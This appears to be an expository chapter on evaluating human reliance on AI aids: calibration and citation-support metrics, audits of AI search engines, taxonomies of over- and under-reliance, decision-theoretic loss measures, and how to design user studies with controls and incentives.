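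Measured reliability also depends on whether claims or whole summaries are counted. Although 89.0% of the claims had support, only 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who acts on a whole summary.

Evaluators can also measure support separately for each type of source. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested AI models on an exam in periodontology, the treatment of gum disease. In one test of GPT-5, about 62% of citations to journal articles were fully verified, compared with 36% of citations to books.

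### Testing system confidence

A confidence figure is itself a statement about reliability, so an evaluator can test it. One answer is not enough, because even a perfectly calibrated aid will be wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%. The evaluator has to collect many answers, group them by stated confidence, and compare that confidence with the share that are right. Here is an invented set of 400 answers:

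| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 144 | 72% | 18 points |
| 70% | 120 | 78 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 80 | 44 | 55% | 5 points |

A user who took the 90% figure literally would expect 20 of those 200 answers to be wrong, but 56 are. The aid is overconfident when it shows 90% or 70%, and underconfident when it shows 50%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) combines these gaps into one number, giving more weight to larger groups:

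ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*acc*ᵦ − *conf*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, *acc*ᵦ is the share of the group that is right, and *conf*ᵦ is the group's average stated confidence. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. A perfectly calibrated aid would have an ECE of zero. For the 400 answers, the ECE is (0.5 × 18) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 5) = 11.5 percentage points.

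An ECE of zero does not guarantee that a confidence figure is useful. The aid in the example is right on 66.5% of its answers. If it gave every answer a confidence of 66.5%, its ECE would be zero, but users would learn nothing about which answers to doubt.

The score also depends on how the evaluator forms the groups. If the 70% and 50% groups were merged, their average stated confidence would be 62% and the aid would be right 61% of the time. Their opposite errors would almost cancel, and the ECE would fall to 9.5 points without any change in the aid. Very small groups tend to inflate the score because chance alone produces gaps. The full table is more informative than the ECE alone and is worth repeating for each kind of case.

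Some aids express confidence in words instead of percentages. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, point out that some researchers have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. An evaluator can still measure how often answers marked "high" are right, and ask users what they take "high" to mean. A mismatch matters because people in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment gained much less from advice with misleading confidence labels.

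### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

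Imagine an answer that makes four statements about a city, with five citations:

- The statement about its population has two citations, and only one of those pages gives the figure.
- The statement about the mayor's age and party has two citations, one for each fact.
- The statement about the city's founding has one citation, to a page that doesn't mention it.
- The statement about its climate has no citation.

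Two of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count as supporting, so citation precision is 60%.

Evaluators need both measures. An aid that cited every page on the web for every statement would have high recall but very low precision. An aid that made ten statements and gave a perfect source for just one would have 100% precision and 10% recall. Neither measure shows whether the statements are true.

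Liu, Zhang and Liang used these measures to audit four AI search engines in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, and 34 people helped judge the responses. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The second measure, citation precision, tended to be lower where people found the responses more helpful. The researchers suspected that engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but included irrelevant material.

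### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Anyone who clicked the links could easily detect some early failures. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* describes a 2025 Columbia Journalism Review study in which more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited made-up or broken web addresses.

Broken links were much rarer in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 AI models as research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. The two audits used different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements that cited them, depending on the model, so a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence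 that the page supports the statement.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of statements supported by their cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Their method applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so some of the failures may be for sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover.

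Other audits found frequent failures. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, measured citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies.

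Answers can become more accurate while their links support them less well. The AI company Oumi tested Google's summaries on 4,326 factual questions, before and after Google upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

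Xu and colleagues audited the same product in March and April 2026 and found that only 11.0% of claims lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. The researchers could not read cited social media posts. If those posts supported every claim they might have covered, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

The two audits measured different things. Oumi used difficult questions with known answers and looked for full support. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, counted each claim separately, and accepted support in broader terms from any page the summary cited. An audit's percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which questions it used, what it counted and how it defined support.

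### When the truth is unknown or late

Evaluators can't immediately check some answers, such as a difficult diagnosis or a forecast. They can instead ask a panel of experts, wait for the outcome, or plant cases whose answers they already know, but each method introduces its own error.

An expert panel's mistakes distort the aid's score. If an aid's true-or-false verdicts are right 95% of the time, a panel's are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on only 86% of cases, so the aid will look worse than it is. If the experts make the same mistakes as the aid, perhaps because both rely on the same textbook, the aid will look better than it is. The panel should at least give its verdict before seeing the aid's.

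Researchers often measure agreement among experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Xu and colleagues had an AI model check the claims, then asked two people to recheck 100 of its verdicts. The two reached a kappa of 0.94, and the model matched their final judgement on 98 of the 100. That is good evidence that the checks were consistent, but two people who misread the rules in the same way would also have a high kappa.

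Measuring reliability by waiting for outcomes can miss the most important errors. Suppose an aid reads 1,000 scans. It flags 100, of which 80 show cancer, and clears 900, of which 45 also show cancer, so it is right on 935 scans. If doctors take biopsies only from the flagged patients, the aid will appear to be right 80% of the time in the early records, which will omit the 45 missed cancers. Following up a random sample of the cleared patients would reveal the problem. The developers may also have replaced the aid by the time the results arrive.

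A late check can also make a right answer look wrong. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the support rate for claims about climate was only 48.2%, mainly because weather pages had changed before the researchers saved them. Evaluators can avoid this by saving each cited page when the answer appears.

Seeded cases, which evaluators plant with known answers, may not resemble the cases that users bring. Liu, Hong and colleagues invented a concept that no other web page discussed, so their posts had no competition. Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that their posts on other topics mostly did not affect the platforms' answers. Their result on eight of ten platforms therefore doesn't show how often false posts affect answers on well-covered subjects.

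Planted falsehoods can also spread beyond the test. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two preprints about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up", but ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini treated the condition as real, and some scientists cited the preprints. Evaluators who control the aid can avoid this by planting false documents in a private copy of its document collection.

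## Deciding what counts as appropriate reliance

Once evaluators know which of an aid's answers were right, they need a standard for judging how users responded to them. Under the usual standard, accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. But users can score well by this standard without looking at the aid, and they can lose points for sensible decisions that turn out wrong.

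### What the usual rule hides

Suppose a user and an aid each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 80 right, with unrelated errors. Both are right on 64 questions, only the aid is right on 16, only the user is right on another 16, and both are wrong on 4. If the user never looks at the aid, their final answers still match 64 of its 80 right answers and differ from 16 of its 20 wrong ones. By the usual rule, this user accepts 80% of the aid's right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones without relying on it.

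This score, like the number of correct decisions, can rise simply because people accept more answers from an aid that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, reports results consistent with this. Adding explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

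To see what the aid changed, an evaluator has to record the user's answer before the advice appears. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers label these combinations and distinguishes three views.

| First answer | Aid's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
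|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
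| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

The usual rule, known as the traditional view, labels reliance using only the aid's answer and the person's final answer. Someone who was wrong from the start, received wrong advice and stayed wrong therefore counts as over-reliant, even though the aid may not have changed their answer.

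The appropriateness view comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). The paper leaves out the four combinations in which the user's initial answer and the aid's advice are both right or both wrong. If the two agree and the user keeps the answer, it is impossible to tell whether the user relied on the aid or on their own judgment. If the user abandons an answer that the aid shares, they are no longer choosing which of the two to rely on.

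That is a reasonable way to study reliance, but it can miss much of what an evidence display does. Suppose the journalist from the earlier example first thinks the population claim is false, and the aid agrees. The journalist then reads the census table, sees a fall of 11% and marks the claim as true. The display has corrected the decision, but the appropriateness view leaves this case out. It also leaves out the opposite case, in which a misleading document leads someone to abandon a right answer that the aid had confirmed.

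The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps both cases and classifies each outcome by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Its term "over-reliance" can confuse readers because it covers any switch to the aid's answer, including one that corrects a mistake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, two took this view, ten took the traditional view, and ten took the appropriateness view. If evaluators publish the count for all eight combinations, readers can apply whichever view they prefer.

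### Two ratios for disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the remaining four combinations with two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers that the user changed to match right advice) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

Relative self-reliance = (right first answers that the user kept despite wrong advice) / (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

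The user who ignored the aid has a relative AI reliance of 0 out of 16, or 0%, and a relative self-reliance of 16 out of 16, or 100%. Someone who always follows the aid has the reverse. Evaluators have to judge a display on both ratios, because anything that makes people switch more often tends to raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found such a trade-off. Relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features influenced the AI. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with the fall in self-reliance somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. An evaluator who calculated only relative AI reliance would have seen an improvement.

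Schemmer and colleagues tried out their ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first answered without the AI, then saw its verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted in the review. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

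Because each review had only two possible answers, subtracting relative self-reliance from 100% gives the share of right first answers that people abandoned for wrong advice. Setting that share beside relative AI reliance shows how well people told right advice from wrong:

| Display | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
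| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the verdict-only group's relative self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A simpler explanation for the table's figures is that people rarely switched, whatever the quality of the advice. The highlighted words seem to have helped a little, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant and the fall in relative self-reliance was not.

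### How one user can seem to rely both too much and too little

The two ratios measure what users did, but not the best result they could have achieved. Suppose a user and an aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The aid is right on 90% of the 60 cases that involve claims about dates, and on 25% of the 40 that involve claims about causes. Always following the aid gives 54 + 10 = 64 correct decisions, and always ignoring it gives 36.

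This user accepts the aid's answer 80% of the time, regardless of the type of claim, which gives 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 36 = 58.4 correct decisions. Always following the aid would have given 64, which suggests under-reliance. But on average, 28.8 of the user's errors come from accepting wrong answers and only 12.8 from rejecting right ones, which suggests over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify a contradiction in published research. When people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual rule to the same experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues argue that the rule fails to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

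The rule also treats every error alike. Following a wrong answer is a small misjudgement if the aid and the user were about equally likely to be right, and a large one if the user was far more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance by the resulting loss in correct decisions, or in whatever other payoff matters.

### Separating how often from when

Their framework compares the user with an imaginary rational chooser who sees the case, the user's own answer and the aid's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The chooser must pick one of the two answers.

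| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the user adopts the aid's answer | 80% |
| Rational baseline | Best score from either always following the aid or always ignoring it | 64 |
| Rational benchmark | Best score from choosing case by case | 84 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Best score possible at the user's own reliance level | 74 |
| Behavioural performance | The user's actual score | 58.4 |

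The rational chooser follows the aid on dates and ignores it on causes, which gives 54 + 30 = 84 correct decisions. This chooser accepts 60% of the aid's answers, so 60% is the appropriate reliance level and a user who accepts 80% over-relies. A chooser who had to accept 80% would accept all 60 answers about dates and 20 about causes, for an expected score of 54 + 5 + 15 = 74.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is 84 − 64 = 20 correct decisions. This is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of following a fixed policy, and Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

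Reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline) = (84 − 74) / 20 = 0.5

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (74 − 58.4) / 20 = 0.78

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to 1.28, and any total above 1 means the user did worse than the better fixed policy.

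The split matters when someone has to decide how to help. The obvious advice to a user who over-relies is to rely less, but this user would be worse off for taking it:

| What the user does | Reliance level | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of answers of both types | 80% | 58.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Accepts 60% of answers of both types | 60% | 52.8 | 0 | 1.56 |
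| Accepts every answer | 100% | 64 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% about dates, 40% about causes | 70% | 71.2 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Cutting acceptance to the appropriate level of 60% removes the reliance loss but lowers the score to 52.8, because the user rejects many good answers about dates. As long as this user can't tell the two types of claim apart, accepting everything is the best policy. A display that helped the user separate them even roughly, as in the last row, would help more. Accepting everything gives zero discrimination loss regardless of skill, because the user never chooses between answers.

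Payoffs can also account for some errors being more serious than others. Suppose an aid labels two drugs safe to combine, a pharmacist suspects a dangerous interaction, and the aid is right in 75% of such disagreements. If wrongly combining the drugs does ten times as much harm as needlessly withholding one, the expected harm is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from following the aid and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from overruling it, so the pharmacist should overrule the aid even though it is probably right.

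### Applying the framework to real experiments

Evaluators don't know the true probabilities, so they have to estimate the benchmark from their results. Guo and colleagues warn that this is hard when every case is different, because a simulated chooser could learn which side was right each time and score 100 in the example above, not 84. They treat such a score as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and check the estimate on data they didn't use to form the groups.

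Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, mainly using the upper limit, and confirmed their conclusions using grouped cases. In one of the experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI of comparable accuracy. They did better than both the AI and unaided people, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which suggests that a display for this task should help people spot the AI's errors, and that lowering their general trust would achieve little.

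In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even someone who knew exactly when to use the participants' judgements instead of the AI's would have gained little from them. Finding no benefit from a display in such a task would not show that the display was bad.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. The two groups had similar scores, but those who predicted before seeing the AI's answer had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

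Guo and colleagues' framework has three limits for evaluating evidence displays. It assumes that an explanation adds no information for a chooser who already sees the case and the aid's answer. That suits highlighted words in a hotel review, but a census table from elsewhere is new information, so the evaluator should count it as part of the information the chooser has. An informative document can then raise the benchmark, while a placebo display does not change it. The framework also covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a user who averages two estimates or finds a third answer in the documents. Finally, discrimination loss has more than one possible cause, since a user may misjudge the aid's chances of being right or their own.

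### Whether people with an aid beat the better of the two

The rational baseline is also a common threshold for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely appropriately on an aid only if they perform better with it than either they or the aid would alone. By that definition, the participants in their hotel-review experiment did not rely on the aid appropriately.

People using an AI do not reach this mark on average, according to the broadest evidence available. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). These figures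 average very different experiments, so they don't show what share of combinations succeeded.

Much depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI had the same accuracy:

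| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would also score 69% on hotel reviews if they accepted about 78% of the AI's answers at random. Accepting answers at random could not produce the 90% for birds, which is higher than either people or the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

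The task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance on average when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as most users of evidence displays do. It may have improved performance when people created something such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically significant.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). As of October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked the agents'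 work on only 30 papers at each stage.

The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat that association as a hypothesis for future experiments, and such gains need not come from better discrimination.

Human and AI judgements can still complement each other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out. The difficulty seems to come from asking one person to decide, case by case, whose answer to use.

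Requiring people with an aid to outperform both the aid alone and people alone can be the wrong standard. Where the law or ethics require a human decision, the aid can't be used alone, so the relevant comparison is with people working unaided. The standard can also be too low, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people met it but remained well below the benchmark.

### Sensible reliance that turns out badly

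In the example with 100 disagreements, the rational chooser still gets 16 cases wrong, by accepting six wrong answers about dates and rejecting ten right ones about causes. Nobody with the same information could do better on average, yet the usual rule counts the six as over-reliance and the ten as under-reliance. The chooser's relative AI reliance is 54 out of 64, or 84%, and relative self-reliance is 30 out of 36, or 83%, so even perfect judgement does not bring either ratio to 100%.

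*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual rule outcome-graded reliance and makes two objections to it. First, the rule depends on facts that nobody has when the decision is made. Going to the best doctor in the world is a sound choice even if the treatment happens to fail. Second, the rule can give opposite grades to identical decisions. If a bank receives two loan applications with the same details, and the AI recommends approving both, following the AI counts as appropriate for the borrower who repays and inappropriate for the one who defaults.

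They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow the aid when they can expect it to outperform them. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an aid that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the aid is wrong. Many researchers blur the two standards. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), for instance, define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate, "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans".

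Under strategy-graded reliance, it is hard to decide what information the expectation should be based on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. Users could go by the aid's past record alone, but then they would always make the same choice and could never outperform whichever is better, themselves or the aid. They could consider the case itself, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow. Or they could consider the aid's answer, for example by accepting every alarm from an aid that rarely gives false ones and checking only when it reports no problem.

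Whether reliance counts as appropriate can depend on which information the evaluator considers. The officers of the Royal Majesty followed a GPS receiver that had been reliable for years, so their reliance was reasonable if we consider only its record, but not if we include the second receiver and the lookouts' reports, which were available on the bridge. A standard that counts only what users noticed would excuse almost any carelessness, while counting everything they could have discovered would mean judging them in hindsight. An evaluator should therefore state in advance which information users can fairly be expected to consult.

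Outcomes are still useful for comparing displays. If two similar groups judge the same cases with different displays, bad luck affects both groups about equally, and over many cases the group with better judgement should get more right. But outcomes are a poor guide to whether a single decision was sensible. A target of 100% on either ratio is also unrealistic wherever some errors are unforeseeable.

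Fok and Weld add that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions. In their example, Avery and Blake classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them recognise every right answer. They accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Overall, Avery gets 82% right and Blake 55%, although both rely on the AI almost perfectly. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should look first at how well the person and the AI perform together.

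### The cost of checking

So far we have assumed that users must accept or reject an answer without checking it. In practice they can often check it, and whether they should depends on how long the check takes. Suppose that reading the documents beside an answer takes three minutes and always shows whether the answer is correct, and that each wrong decision takes a newsroom 20 minutes to correct.

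For claims about dates, a journalist who accepts the aid's answer unchecked will be wrong one time in ten. Preventing one of these errors takes ten checks, or 30 minutes, and saves only 20 minutes, so the journalist should accept these answers without checking them. For claims about causes, a journalist who rejects the aid's answer unchecked will be wrong one time in four. Preventing one of these errors takes only four checks, or 12 minutes, so the journalist should check these answers. In general, a conclusive check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the error would waste, exceeds the time the check takes.

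By this standard, a person who skips the documents is not necessarily over-relying. If the display cut the check to one minute, preventing an error about dates would take ten minutes, so the journalist should check those claims too. The journalist should also check them if each check took three minutes but an error could lead to a lawsuit. People do seem to weigh effort against stakes. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

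Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make an AI's answers easier to verify. In their model example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and highlights the path. A person can trace that path much faster than they could solve the maze. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting even 90% of the path might save enough effort to help.

The same display can fail when the question changes slightly. A highlighted path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each one. Similarly, a page giving one city's population can't confirm that the city is the largest in the country unless the display also gives the populations of other large cities.

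The standard should therefore include time as well as correct decisions. A display that halves the time people need to check an answer without changing their accuracy is an improvement. One that makes them slightly more accurate but requires an hour of reading may not be.

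## Running the test: cases, controls and measures

To find out whether a display improves reliance, an evaluator has to watch people use it on cases with known answers. The result depends on the evaluator's choice of cases, controls and measures.

### How many wrong answers to include

A test can't detect over-reliance unless the aid is sometimes wrong. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and each participant judges 20 randomly chosen cases, the average participant will see one wrong answer. Evaluators therefore often oversample errors. If 8 of the 20 answers are wrong, the same participants provide eight times as many observations of responses to errors.

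But people behave differently when errors are common. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling items missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items were targets. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes a similar pattern with a simulated AI that drew boxes around letters. As the AI became more accurate, participants became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

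A test full of errors will therefore probably make users look more watchful than they would be in practice. In the earlier example, users of the informative display accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, those rates give 83 correct decisions per 100. If users accepted 50% of wrong answers once errors became rarer, the total would fall to 81, and the number of accepted errors would rise from 6 to 10. A smaller extra group that sees errors at their natural rate would reveal this change, but reweighting the test results to match the aid's real accuracy would not, because it assumes that behaviour stays the same.

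The evaluator's choice of errors also affects the result. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI that rates teaching videos by planting errors in its ratings and showing the ratings to experts. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A display tested only on glaring errors will look better than it should, so real errors the aid has made are preferable to invented ones.

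The choice of cases can affect the result more than the design being tested. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions. Each person then judged one of five sets of 15 cases. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust in individual predictions departed from the AI's measured performance, and the introduction explained about another 3%.

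Part of that contrast arises because the AI's performance differed between sets, which changed the benchmark even if people's ratings stayed the same. The figures for the raw trust ratings were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%. Even so, two displays tested on different cases are hard to compare. An evaluator should use the same cases for every display, or rotate the cases so that each appears equally often with each display.

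### What to compare the display with

Four conditions allow an evaluator to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the evidence.

| Condition | What participants see | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The case | How well users do alone |
| Aid without display | The case and the answer | The effect of the answer |
| Placebo display | The case, the answer and uninformative evidence | The effect of seeming to have evidence |
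| Real display | The case, the answer and the real evidence | The effect of what the evidence contains |

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used three of these conditions, leaving out the placebo. Without it, an evaluator who finds that people accept more answers can't tell whether they responded to the content of the evidence or merely to its presence.

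The idea comes from social psychology. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes work by Langer and colleagues on "placebic information". They found that people notice when a request comes with no explanation but may be satisfied with an empty one, especially when the request is a small inconvenience.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows how to build a placebo for written explanations. Participants judged how large the error was in an AI's prediction. Some read an explanation written for that prediction, some read a placebo, and others read no explanation. The researchers made the placebos by shuffling the explanations so that each appeared with a prediction it was not written for.

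| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Real explanations raised confidence significantly compared with none, and the rise with placebo explanations narrowly missed significance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the test was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct answer with a real explanation were 1.24 times the odds with none, with a plausible range of 0.68 to 2.28.

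The same method works for other displays. An evaluator can shuffle confidence figures between answers or replace a heatmap with a random one. Lai and Tan used random heatmaps in one condition of their hotel-review experiment, which *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed. Documents need more care, because users who see a census table for the wrong city beside a population claim may take it as a warning that the aid has failed. A better placebo would be a document about the right city, of similar length and appearance, that is equally likely to accompany right and wrong answers. Evaluators should tell participants about the placebo afterwards, particularly if it concerned their health or money.

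### Who takes part and what is at stake for them

The participants should resemble the people who will use the display, but in published research they often don't. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used novices, and that 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Novices are cheap to recruit in large numbers, which is useful when errors are rare. They are the right participants for testing a public search engine but a poor substitute for radiologists.

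Participants' expertise can strongly affect the results. In a mammography study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Testing only beginners would have exaggerated the harm to experts, which was still large.

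The AI suggestions in that study were simulated. Raees and Papangelis found the same approach in seven of the 22 studies they reviewed. Simulation lets the evaluator decide exactly when the aid is wrong, but it can separate the errors from their usual causes. A real aid might fail mainly on blurred images, which attentive users could learn to recognise. An evaluator who places errors at random removes that clue and may underestimate how well people can tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

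Pay matters because checking evidence takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on the AI and its users while neglecting incentives. Ventura and colleagues paid £12 an hour, so three minutes of reading would cost a participant about 60 pence of working time. Suppose a correct decision earns a 10 pence bonus and the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Even a conclusive check is worth a penny on average. A participant who can finish early therefore has good reason to skip the documents, and their doing so is weak evidence of what a doctor would do.

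One solution is to pay for correct decisions and penalise errors in proportion to their real consequences. An evaluator who can't reproduce the real stakes can at least vary the stakes in the test. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) randomly assigned people to low or raised stakes, using both bonus payments and descriptions of the risk. Rewards can also reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, as they did in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

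### Evidence on the page or behind a link

If the documents are on the page, the test measures what people do with the evidence, but if they are behind a link, it also measures whether people open them. Ventura and colleagues chose a fixed panel over an interactive one so that every participant would see the same information.

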